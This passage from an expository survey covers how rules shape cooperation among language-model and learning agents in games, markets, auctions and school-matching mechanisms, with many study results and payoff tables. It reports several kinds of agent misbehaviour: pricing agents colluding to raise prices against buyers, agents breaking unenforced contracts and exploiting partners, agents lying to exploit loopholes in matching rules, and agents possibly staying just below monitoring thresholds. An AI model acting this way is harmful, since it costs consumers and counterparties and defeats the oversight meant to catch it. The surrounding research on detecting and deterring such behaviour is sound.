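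One good proposal is usually enough to help the whole group. The agents' proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did, in 94% of cases in the public goods game and 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trust game was harder, with Claude's contracts succeeding 83% of the time and the other models' contracts between 50% and 67%. Mediators made delegating an equilibrium in 80–89% of cases in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, and less often in the other two games.

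Even a good mediator fails if agents don't use it. GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't delegate to the winning mediator, which explains much of the gap between mediation and contracts in the initial population. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was dominant but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

The team used GPT-5.2 to identify which of 15 kinds of justification appeared in the agents' step-by-step reasoning. The most common under every rule were maximising one's own payoff and looking for an equilibrium. Arguments about reciprocity appeared occasionally under repetition and never under reputation, where 58% of the reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions.

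These findings suggest that the agents cooperated because doing so earned them more points under the rules. The prompts told the agents to maximise their own points, so the findings are weak evidence about what the agents would do with other instructions. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what determined its choice.

### Why more reputation data did not help

Under the reputation rule, all the models except Gemini defected 50–100% of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, before anyone had a record. In later rounds, agents defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had just defected. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so they did not reward a good record.

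The problem is worse in games with more than two players. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) analyses reputation in such games and finds that every stable way of sustaining cooperation follows the same principle, "all good, help; one bad, halt". If 80% of agents are in good standing, an agent in a three-player game has two partners in good standing only 64% of the time, so under this principle it refuses to cooperate in the other 36% of its games.

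More detailed records could in theory have helped agents tell punishment from cheating. But Tewolde and colleagues presented the records as nested lists, with each partner's history containing the histories of that partner's earlier partners, and the models may have struggled to extract the relevant information.

The evidence that fuller records do harm is mixed, however. The team varied the settings in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2:

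| | Simple reputation | Fuller reputation |
|---|---|---|
| **2 rounds of history, 80% chance of another round** | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| **3 rounds, 80%** | 1.41 | 1.36 |
| **4 rounds, 80%** | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| **3 rounds, 70%** | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| **3 rounds, 90%** | 1.32 | 1.41 |

Fuller records did better in two of the five settings, which suggests that the extra information brought no reliable benefit. In the last two rows, both versions did worse with a 90% chance of future rounds than with a 70% chance. This is odd, because a higher chance should make a good reputation more valuable.

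Longer histories can hurt cooperation between regular partners too. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two rounds of history and 20.6% with 80. Cooperation largely recovered when the researchers replaced the real history with an equally long, invented record of cooperation. The models were therefore reacting to what the history contained. With a long history, one early defection could stay in view for dozens of rounds. This effect may not explain the results with two to four rounds of history, where a defection soon drops out of view.

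In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, agents wrote free-form gossip about one another. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarises the result as showing that gossip can sustain cooperation among self-interested language-model agents when each reads the others' messages before acting. A platform that finds a table of past actions ineffective could therefore try written reviews before giving up on reputation.

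### Contracts without automatic enforcement

In the tests by Tewolde and colleagues, the program made every contract payment automatically. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) removed this protection in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, so nothing forced either side to pay or deliver. A customer and a supplier negotiated a catering contract in ordinary language and then carried it out over several weeks, while prices changed and food spoiled.

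Language-model agents broke their agreements and exploited cooperative partners in 16–90% of runs, even when the contract was easy to fulfil. Telling them not to, or adding institutional incentives, reduced this to 2.8–13.1%, but the agents also earned significantly less. Writing a good contract was difficult too. In one setting with high uncertainty, only three of nine pairs of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides.

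Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, also studied enforced agreements, but more complicated ones. Two agents cross a board of red and blue squares, using a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's chips. An agent can promise to supply chips for its partner's later steps, but once it has received help itself, it may gain by breaking the promise. Before the game, the agents can negotiate a contract that lists which agent will supply chips for which squares. The program then transfers the chips automatically, and an agent that has run out of the chips it owes scores zero. The researchers found that such contracts can improve cooperation more than ordinary trading does.

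In one version, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and another language model decided whether it covered each move. The researchers report that this judge was highly accurate. On a real platform, such a judge's mistakes would have the same effect as wrongful and missed fines in Ostrom's meadow, so a designer would need to measure both kinds of error before relying on the contracts.

The best commitment rule may also depend on the market. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) compares commitment rules in simulated bank runs, debt renewals and crowdfunding, and reports that their effectiveness differs across the three.

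### Exchange rules

A buyer and a seller both gain from a deal at any price between what the item is worth to the buyer and what it costs the seller. Most trade is therefore not a social dilemma, and the rules mainly affect which deals happen and who gains from them. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested this in a market with four buyers, who valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers, whose costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade once per round. The total gain is largest when the three highest-value buyers trade with the three lowest-cost sellers, which yields (100 + 90 + 70) − (30 + 45 + 65) = 120.

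Chupilkin kept the values, costs and instructions the same and changed only the rule of exchange:

- In the call market, which works much like the one for stocks, a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
- In the two posted-price markets, one side names take-it-or-leave-it prices and the other side chooses among them.
- In the continuous auction, agents arrive one at a time in random order and either accept an existing offer or post a new one.
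- In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and each pair trades if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's asking price.

Four models played ten markets of five rounds under each rule.

| | Share of possible gains | Trades per round | Buyers' share of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Call market** | 88.6% | 2.55 | under half |
| **Continuous auction** | 71.5% | 2.42 | under half |
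| **Sellers post prices** | 66.5% | 1.52 | 83.7% |
| **Buyers post prices** | 66.2% | 1.41 | 14.3% |
| **Bilateral bargaining** | 56.4% | 1.91 | about half |

The number of trades alone is a poor measure of success. The continuous auction produced nearly as many trades as the call market but much smaller gains. This can happen when the wrong agents trade. For example, if the seller with a cost of 85 replaces the seller with a cost of 30, three trades are still possible, but the total gain drops from 120 to 65.

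The two posted-price rules are almost equally efficient but favor opposite sides. Agents that posted prices tended to make generous offers, so most of the gains went to the other side. Buyers get six times as large a share under one rule as under the other, a difference that a platform would miss if it compared only total gains.

The call market's lead over the continuous auction depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% of the possible gains in the call market and only 35.2% in the continuous auction. Without Gemini, the averages are 84.8% for the call market and 83.6% for the continuous auction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in the continuous auction (81.4%) than in the call market (63.8%). Chupilkin's continuous auction also gave each agent only one turn per round, whereas traders on a real exchange can return and improve their offers.

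Bilateral bargaining was the worst rule for three of the models, but Gemini achieved 81.0% with it. A platform operator who expects many different models might prefer the call market because it worked reasonably well for all four. Chupilkin cautions that the experiment covers only one set of values and costs, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as general properties of these rules.

### Matching rules

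Some markets don't use prices. School places, for example, are often assigned by a matching rule, which uses rankings from pupils and schools to decide who goes where. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested five such rules on language-model agents to see whether the agents would report their preferences truthfully under rules that in theory make honesty the best policy.

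Under deferred acceptance, each applicant first applies to their favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. This continues until no school rejects anyone. An applicant never gains by submitting a false ranking, because applying to a popular school first doesn't make them lose a place elsewhere.

The Boston rule, which Boston once used to assign students to public schools, makes every acceptance final immediately. Suppose Ann prefers school X to school Y, but X will take someone else. While X is rejecting Ann, Y may accept Carl, even though Y ranks Ann higher. Ann would have done better to list Y first. Under deferred acceptance, Y would have dropped Carl when Ann applied.

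Each test had five applicants and five places. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, five sets of preferences and three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries), and ran each combination 100 times. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes it easier for an agent to find a lie that benefits it. For comparison, the researchers also let agents negotiate freely in up to 30 rounds of messages.

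A match is stable if no applicant and school would both rather have each other than what they got. Deferred acceptance produced stable matches in at least 86% of runs for every combination. When agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners, even the best combination produced stable matches in only 60% of runs. Negotiation worked better when applicants could choose whom to approach, and three of the 30 combinations then produced stable matches in 99% or more of runs. A matching rule is therefore not always necessary for stability, but deferred acceptance produced stable matches much more dependably.

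Agents were also more honest than people have been in comparable experiments:

| | Is honesty always the best policy? | People who were honest | Agents that were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deferred acceptance** | Yes | about 55% | 95% |
| **Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance** | No | about 70% | 87% |
| **Choosing in random order** | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |

The efficiency-adjusted rule reruns deferred acceptance after removing applications that blocked others without helping the applicant who made them. This can improve the result for applicants, but they can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. Agents were less honest under this rule than under ordinary deferred acceptance, as the theory predicts, but people were more honest. The agents' instructions for these two rules came from the experiment with people. Their instructions for choosing in random order differed from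 those people received, so the figures for that rule are less comparable.

Under the Boston rule, agents often lied, and the liars usually got a place they liked at least as much as the one they would have had if everyone had been honest. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, lying often hurt the agents that did it. A rule with a loophole may therefore do worse with agents than with people, particularly if the loophole is easy to find.

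The main exception to the theory was a rule called top trading cycles. Each applicant points to their favourite school, and each school points to the applicant it ranks highest. Wherever the pointers form a loop, the applicants in it get the schools they pointed to, and the process repeats with everyone who is left. Applicants can't gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule either, but Gemini's rate of honest reporting was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted rule. GPT-5.2's rate was higher under top trading cycles than under the efficiency-adjusted rule. The researchers suggest that some agents misunderstood the procedure or tried to outsmart it, but they couldn't tell which. They ran GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning switched off, so a model that reasons for longer might do better.

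Agents were also less honest overall when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, even though the rules and preferences were identical. A platform should therefore test a rule with the exact description its users' agents will read.

The agents may have succeeded partly because their training data described these rules. The prompts didn't name the rules or mention that honesty was the best policy, but some agents did both in their reasoning. A platform that invents a new rule can't rely on training data to describe it. Hoshino and colleagues suggest publishing explanations of a rule and its properties, so that future models can use them when choosing how to act.

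## Rules for markets in which cooperation between agents does harm

Tewolde and colleagues scored each rule by how much the players gained, which makes sense if the game affects nobody else. Sellers in a market also gain by cooperating, but this harms their customers.

Suppose two sellers offer the same product and have no costs. Each decides how much to sell, and the price is 12 minus the total amount sold. If each sells 3, the price is 6 and each earns 18. If each sells 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one sells 4 and the other sells 3, the price is 5, so they earn 20 and 15.

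| | Seller 2 sells 3 | Seller 2 sells 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 sells 3** | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
| **Seller 1 sells 4** | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means holding back supply by selling only 3.

The matrix leaves out the buyers. Their gain, called consumer surplus, is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid. When the sellers cooperate, they sell a total of 6 units at a price of 6. The surplus falls from almost 6 on the first unit to nothing on the last, so it averages 3 per unit and totals 18. When the sellers compete, they sell a total of 8 units at a price of 4, and the surplus averages 4 per unit and totals 32.

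| | Sellers' total | Consumer surplus | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both sell 3** | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| **Both sell 4** | 32 | 32 | 64 |

Cooperation brings the sellers 4 and costs the buyers 14, so the rules that helped agents in the earlier experiments would do harm here. If the sellers meet repeatedly, the threat of permanent retaliation can keep output at 3 each as long as the chance of another round is at least 1/2, the same threshold as in the cap trade. If an enforceable contract made each seller pay the other 3 for holding back, holding back would be the dominant strategy even in a single round.

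A designer's welfare function *W* therefore has to specify whose welfare counts, and how much. Suppose *W* is the sellers' total profit plus *w* times the consumer surplus. Cooperation scores 36 + 18*w* and competition scores 32 + 32*w*, so the designer should prefer competition when *w* is above 2/7. A designer who values a dollar for buyers as much as 30 cents for sellers would prefer competition, while one who gives buyers no weight would prefer cooperation.

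Some coordination between sellers helps buyers, however. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) analyses sellers whose algorithms choose both a price and a bid for advertising space. Coordinating on low bids reduces the sellers' advertising costs, which can lead to lower prices. A rule against all coordination could take that benefit away.

### Sellers that learn to charge more

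The evidence from German petrol stations showed that prices can rise when sellers adopt pricing software, but not what the software had learned. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied this directly by having simple algorithms compete in a simulated market. Each algorithm kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price it could charge, given both sellers' recent prices. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried one at random. Each time, it then corrected the estimate for the price it had just charged. This method is called Q-learning.

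The algorithms had no instructions to collude, could not communicate, and started with no information about the market. They still settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to high prices. With three or four sellers, prices were lower but still clearly collusive.

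The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, although prices started rising much earlier. Few firms could train an algorithm for that long, and competitors could exploit it in the meantime. Language models remove this obstacle because they can set reasonable prices from the start.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and their own sales, and could leave notes for themselves. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention cooperation or that the competitor was also software. They ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. One included a reminder not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and the other included a statement that undercutting the competitor's price usually increases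 sales.

Prices exceeded the competitive level under both versions. They were much higher under the first, where the firms' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given the first version also answered that lower prices sell more, so the second version probably changed what they took into account rather than the information they had.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues restarted the runs from an early round and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had with its own notes. Concern about a price war was therefore one cause of the high prices. The main experiment used models from 2023, but the researchers have since found similar results with GPT-5.2.

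Newer experiments suggest that collusion depends on the number and type of agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that prices rose by 36% with three patient language-model agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. When a language-model agent faced a Q-learning algorithm, the two did not reach lasting collusion within 1,000 rounds, and prices stayed close to competitive levels. A market with several sellers using different kinds of software may therefore be at less risk of collusion than the standard experiment with two identical agents suggests.

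Replacing an agent is less promising. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna in which the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.93. The researchers counted a market as collusive if both prices were between about $1.70 and $2.32. Three of five markets became collusive within 30 rounds, and the other two stayed above the monopoly price. The researchers then ran the three collusive markets for ten more rounds each, with the same agents, one new agent, or two new agents. Both prices stayed in the collusive range in all 30 additional rounds with the same agents, but in only 9 of 30 with one new agent and 1 of 30 with two. However, prices left the range by going up, because the new agents started near the price ceiling in their instructions. A regulator who looked only at how often prices were in the collusive range would have thought that replacing agents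 worked.

Monitoring what agents write has limits too. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) concludes that reading an agent's reasoning is not enough to detect collusion. In one experiment it describes, the model whose written reasoning most faithfully reflected its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. In another, sellers colluded much more when they could message each other, and less under regulatory oversight.

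### Enforced rules and a written prohibition

A platform could tell agents not to collude, or it could monitor them and impose penalties. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Institutional AI* (2026), using a market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) where language-model agents had learned to divide products between them. In this market, two firms each make two products and choose how much of each to sell. Each firm can make one product more cheaply than the other firm.

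The team tested three regimes. In the first, the agents only had instructions to maximise profit. In the second, their prompts also prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring their decisions. In the third, the prohibition was replaced by public rules with automatic enforcement, which worked as follows:

1. A monitoring program checks the firms' output for four warning signs: the firms make large changes in the same direction, their quantities stay unusually similar, one firm dominates a product, or a firm specialises in one product. The program uses fixed thresholds and no language model.
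2. If a sign crosses its threshold, the program opens a case. A second program applies the published rules, which lead from a warning to fines and finally to suspension.
3. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm can't sell anything for several rounds.
4. Each firm's prompt shows its status, the penalties and what it must do to recover, as well as the other firm's status. Two rounds of good conduct earn a credit, which the firm can use to reduce a fine.

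The programs never change the quantities that an agent chooses, so a firm can go on specialising if it is willing to pay the penalty. As with Ostrom's herders, the expected penalty has to be larger than the gain from breaking the rule.

The team tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with each of the others. Each of the six pairings played 15 runs under every regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. The researchers gave each run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far specialisation and the dominance of one firm exceeded their levels in the competitive equilibrium.

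| | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean collusion tier** | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| **Severe collusion** | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Strong or severe collusion** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| **Firms' total profit** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition did not reliably improve results. The mean tier fell from 3.2 to 2.4 with two Grok agents but rose from 2.9 to 3.6 with two GPT-5 Mini agents. Like Rose's instruction to her agent, the prohibition left the payoffs unchanged. The enforced rules lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. If those rules had no effect, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

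The rules worked through enforcement as well as threat. Over the 90 runs, the programs issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. Only nine runs had no enforcement. A platform that adopted such rules should therefore expect to enforce them regularly, so the cost of wrongful fines matters.

The main weakness of the study is that the collusion tier measures how firms divide the market, which is not the same as harm to buyers. This can be checked with the demand and costs from the earlier experiment. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total output of that product, and each firm makes one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50. The first row below is the competitive equilibrium, and the other two are possible alternatives:

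| Each firm's sales (cheaper product, other product) | Price | Profit per firm | Collusion tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **About 47 and 27** | 63.33 | 1,444 | 0 |
| **80 and 5** | 57.50 | 1,438 | 4 |
| **30 and 30** | 70.00 | 1,500 | 0 |

In the second row, the firms have almost completely divided the market, so the run counts as severe collusion, even though they sell more in total than in the equilibrium and buyers pay less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that agents in the earlier experiment often settled on roughly this split. In the third row, the firms restrict output and raise the price, but their tier is 0 because they share both products equally.

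The study doesn't report consumer surplus, so it can't show whether buyers gained from the enforced rules. The fall in profits doesn't show that they did, because the programs deducted fines from profits. The monitoring program also checked for specialisation and dominance, the two things that determine the tier, so agents could improve their score by spreading their output more evenly, without lowering prices.

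Comparing the three regimes also doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices, which told firms to diversify and reminded them of their status every round. The researchers tried several versions of the enforced rules in pilot runs and chose one that reduced severe collusion, while the prohibition was a single fixed text. Better wording might have made the prohibition more effective, since wording strongly affected prices in the GPT-4 experiment.

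Finally, the monitoring program had exact data on how much each firm sold, and the market had only two firms, which could not talk to each other. The researchers warn that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. The experiment is good evidence that penalties change these agents' behavior when a prohibition doesn't, but a platform would still need to test whether its own penalties lower prices.

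### Platform rules for algorithmic sellers

A platform can also make collusion less profitable without detecting it. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) studied rules about which sellers a shopping site shows its customers.

Under the simple rule, customers see only the cheapest sellers. If sellers compete, each cuts its price to stay visible. In the researchers' model, buyers then gain even if the site hides up to about 63% of the products. But if the sellers collude, they can all charge the same high price and take turns being visible. Prices fall a little, but buyers lose more from having fewer products to choose from.

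The second rule also takes past prices into account. The cheapest seller gets the top position and keeps it as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. This weakens the threat of retaliation that holds a cartel together, because the other sellers can't easily take back the customers that a seller gains by cutting its price.

In the simulations, for example, the margin was 0.3 and no seller could charge less than 1, so a seller in the top position could charge 1.3 forever without losing its place. When the two sellers' products were quite different, this would earn it slightly more than its half of the profit from collusion. Each seller would then rather take the top position than collude, however much it cares about future profits.

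Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on pairs of Q-learning algorithms. Without either rule, the algorithms charged 1.68 when the products were quite different, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a fully collusive price of 1.93. These are the changes under each rule, with the second rule at its most effective setting:

| | Price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple rule, different products** | −7% | −7% |
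| **Simple rule, similar products** | −8% | +35% |
| **Second rule, different products** | −18% | +25% |
| **Second rule, similar products** | −15% | +75% |

The simple rule helped buyers only when the products were similar, because losing some variety then mattered less. The second rule helped whether the products were similar or different, though not for every setting of the algorithms. With different products, consumer surplus rose in 68% of the settings the researchers tried, compared with 13% under the simple rule. With three sellers instead of two, the figures were 98% and 0%.

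Some results contradicted the theory. In theory, the second rule works best when every customer sees only the top seller, but prices jumped back up in that case. The seller without the top position sold nothing over a wide range of prices, so its algorithm had no way to learn which prices were better. A larger margin caused a similar problem. When the algorithms could track who held the top position, the gain for buyers rose from 25% to 50%. A platform that uses such a rule should therefore explain it to the sellers and let some customers see every product.

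However, the platform may not want to adopt the rule. Many platforms take a share of sellers' revenue, and both rules lowered the revenue per customer in these simulations. To break even, the platform would need each 1% rise in consumer surplus to attract about 0.3% more customers if the products are similar, and 2% more if they are different. In the published version of the study, Johnson and colleagues (2023) add that large gains may require treating sellers unequally, which conflicts with Zlotkin and Rosenschein's criterion of symmetry.

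A platform can contribute to the harm. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) considers customers who let AI agents shop for them. The platform ranks the products and the sellers write the descriptions, and each can profit from the shopping agents' biases. Together they can harm buyers more than either could alone, without communicating or observing what the other does, so a competition authority looking for an agreement would not find one. If the platform also sets the rules, someone else may need to check how those rules affect buyers.

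### Auctions with learning bidders

When bidders in an auction collude, they gain and the seller loses. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) compared two common formats for selling online advertising space. In both, the highest bidder wins. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the other bidder's bid in a second-price auction.

In a simulation, two Q-learning algorithms bid for an item worth 1 to each of them, choosing from 19 bids between 0.05 and 0.95. In the equilibrium of a single auction, whether first-price or second-price, both bid 0.95 and the seller gets 0.95. The simulation ran each format 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run. The second-price auctions ended up at the equilibrium and brought in 0.95 on average, while the first-price auctions brought in only 0.24.

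Suppose both algorithms in a first-price auction are bidding 0.30:

1. One of them tries 0.40 and wins every time, so it keeps bidding 0.40.
2. The other now loses with 0.30. It tries different bids until it also settles on 0.40.
3. Each now wins half the auctions, as before, but pays more. Its estimate for 0.40 falls.
4. An algorithm corrects only the estimate for the bid it has just made, so its estimate for 0.30 is still fairly high from earlier. Both eventually go back to 0.30.

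In a first-price auction, a winning bidder also has a reason to lower its bid until it is just above the other's. In a second-price auction, lowering a winning bid saves nothing, so bids that have risen tend to stay high. The researchers tested several other explanations, including that only the second-price auction has a dominant strategy, but this one fitted the simulations best.

The remedy is to require the seller to announce the winning bid after each auction. An algorithm can then calculate what every other bid would have earned and correct all its estimates at once. After step 2, it would calculate that a bid of 0.30 now loses. When the algorithms used this information, first-price revenue rose to nearly the competitive level. When Google switched to first-price auctions for display advertising in 2019, it began telling bidders the minimum bid they would have needed to win.

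An analyst who relied on equilibrium alone would probably have missed these results. In theory, both formats have collusive equilibria when auctions are repeated. If bidders see only who won, collusion should be easier in the second-price format, but these algorithms bid competitively in that format. Theory also suggests that more information makes it easier to notice and punish a bidder who stops colluding, but here it made bidding more competitive.

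It is less clear how far the result extends. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) attributes the low first-price revenue to specific versions of Q-learning with identical bidders, but Fish and colleagues found that language-model agents also bid collusively in first-price auctions. A seller could reasonably announce winning bids as a precaution, but should test the change with the kinds of bidders it has.

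### Collusion or poor learning

The bidding algorithms had no memory of earlier auctions, so they could not have been deliberately punishing each other. This raises the question of whether such results are collusion. Abada and Lambin (2023) argue that some apparent collusion arises because algorithms don't explore enough. An algorithm that stops experimenting too early may never learn that a lower price would earn it more. In their simulations, algorithms that bought and sold stored electricity quickly arrived at decisions that looked collusive.

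If so, the high prices might disappear once firms use better algorithms, and simulations would exaggerate the danger. Calvano and colleagues had already noted a sign of this problem in earlier research by Waltman and Kaymak. Algorithms that ignored the future and had no memory could not sustain collusion in equilibrium, yet they restricted output even more than algorithms that could remember and punish.

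Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, accept that collusion is sometimes spurious in this sense, depending on how, and how much, algorithms explore. But an earlier version of their reply, *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, argues that algorithms that explore at random do learn truly collusive strategies. The punishments in the 2020 experiment support this, because a mere failure to find a better price would not explain why an algorithm retaliates against a price cut and then returns to the old price.

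Firms might replace algorithms that explore badly, but this wouldn't eliminate collusion, at least for Q-learning algorithms. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2023) analyzed a metagame in which two firms choose how often their Q-learning algorithms experiment. The firms choose to explore more than would be best for their joint profit, because the algorithm that explores more can take advantage of the other. This weakens collusion, but Conjeaud proved that in every equilibrium both firms still earn more than they would under competition.

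Buyers pay the same high price whether sellers are colluding or learning badly, but the best remedy depends on the cause. If sellers keep prices high by threatening to retaliate, a platform can protect a seller that cuts its price, as Johnson and colleagues' second rule does. If the algorithms haven't learned that lower prices would earn more, the platform can give them more information, as in the first-price auctions. Abada and Lambin suggest that a regulator could also intervene while the algorithms are learning.

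Language-model agents may need both remedies. The GPT-4 agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war, but some charged even more than a monopolist would, which is a mistake rather than successful collusion. The new GPT-6-Luna agents also charged more than a monopolist would, before they had any experience of their competitor. Protecting sellers from retaliation would do little to reduce those opening prices, but a lower price ceiling in the instructions might reduce them.

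## What the Prisoner's Dilemma can show and what it leaves out

The cap trade, the herders' meadow and the market with two sellers are all stylised games, deliberately kept minimal so that an analyst can study one incentive in isolation. No real seller has to choose between selling exactly 3 units and exactly 4, for example. Whether such simplifications matter depends on what the analyst uses the game for.

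### What a minimal game is good for

A stylised game can prove that a failure is possible. In the cap trade, both agents are loyal to their owners and make no mistakes, yet each owner gets 1 when both could have had 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the dilemma depends only on the order of the payoffs. Defecting alone must beat mutual cooperation, which must beat mutual defection, which must beat cooperating alone.

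One example can also refute a general claim. Flood and Dresher, who ran the early experiment at Rand, seem to have valued the Prisoner's Dilemma as a counterexample to the idea that a game's Nash equilibria are its natural solutions. The market with two sellers refutes the claim that cooperation between agents always benefits people, even if no real market looks like it.

Minimal games can separate motives that usually occur together. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two reasons to defect: greed, the wish to exploit a partner that cooperates, and fear, the wish to avoid being exploited by one that doesn't. Both are present in the cap trade, where defecting raises a player's payoff from 2 to 3 if the partner cooperates and from 0 to 1 if the partner defects. Studying either motive alone requires a different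 game.

Researchers can also use a stylised game to compare rules under the same conditions. Tewolde and colleagues kept each game's payoffs the same while switching between repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts, so differences in the results came from the rules and chance. A platform that tried four rules on its customers, one after another, would find it much harder to rule out other causes, such as a change of season.

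Explaining or predicting a real case requires evidence about that case. *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) treats a Prisoner's Dilemma explanation as a causal claim that the agents' payoffs, information and rationality produced the outcome, and that different payoffs or information would have produced a different one. To say that restaurant tables sit empty because booking is a Prisoner's Dilemma, an analyst would need evidence of what a spare table is worth to users and how they would respond if it cost them something. Real cases also differ from the game. A price war between two petrol stations, for example, resembles it in some respects but not others. The game's simplifications don't rule out an explanation if they make no difference to the point at issue, but someone has to show that they don't.

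### One rule in three games

Suppose a platform publishes a recommendation that every agent can read but none has to follow, and it neither rewards agents that comply nor fines those that don't. How much this rule achieves depends on the game the agents are playing.

In the cap trade, it achieves no more than a non-binding promise would, because keeping the cap is still the dominant strategy.

The Stag Hunt, where it takes both hunters to catch the stag, has no greed, only fear. In this version, a hunter who goes for hares gets 3 whatever the other does:

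| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt has two equilibria, one in which both hunters go for the stag and one in which both hunt hares. If a hunter thinks the other will go for the stag with probability *q*, hunting the stag brings an average of 4*q* and hunting hares brings 3, so the stag is worth the risk only if *q* is above 3/4. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either will hunt hares, even though both would do better hunting the stag together.

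A recommendation to hunt the stag can settle which animal the hunters pursue. It gives each hunter a reason to expect the other to hunt the stag, so each wants to hunt it too. The recommendation has to be public, because a hunter who receives it privately learns nothing about what the other will do. The platform also has to recommend the right animal, because a recommendation to hunt hares would be just as stable but would leave each hunter 1 worse off.

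The required level of trust depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. In the version that Leibo and colleagues use, two hunters who both go for hares get only 1 each. Hunting the stag is then worth the risk if *q* is above 1/2, so a recommendation could be nearly enough even if each hunter sees only an even chance that the other will follow it.

Chicken has greed but no fear. It takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. For a less dramatic example, take two delivery robots that meet at a narrow doorway:

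| | Second waits | Second goes |
|---|---|---|
| **First waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First goes** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each robot does better by going if the other waits, and by waiting if the other goes. The game has two equilibria in which one robot goes and the other waits, and each robot prefers a different one. In a third equilibrium, each goes with probability 1/2, so they collide a quarter of the time and get an average payoff of 2 each.

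Recommending that both robots wait doesn't help, because a robot that expects the other to comply gets 4 by going and 3 by waiting. It can even do harm, because if each robot expects the other to comply, both go and collide. Recommending that one of them wait, without saying which, is no better. But if the platform recommends that the northbound robot wait, neither gains by ignoring the advice. The northbound robot gets 1 by waiting and 0 by going, and the other gets 4 by going and 3 by waiting.

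The owner of the northbound robot might still object, because the robot gets 1, which is less than the average of 2 it could get with no recommendation. If the platform tosses a coin each time and announces who waits, each robot averages 2.5, so both owners gain.

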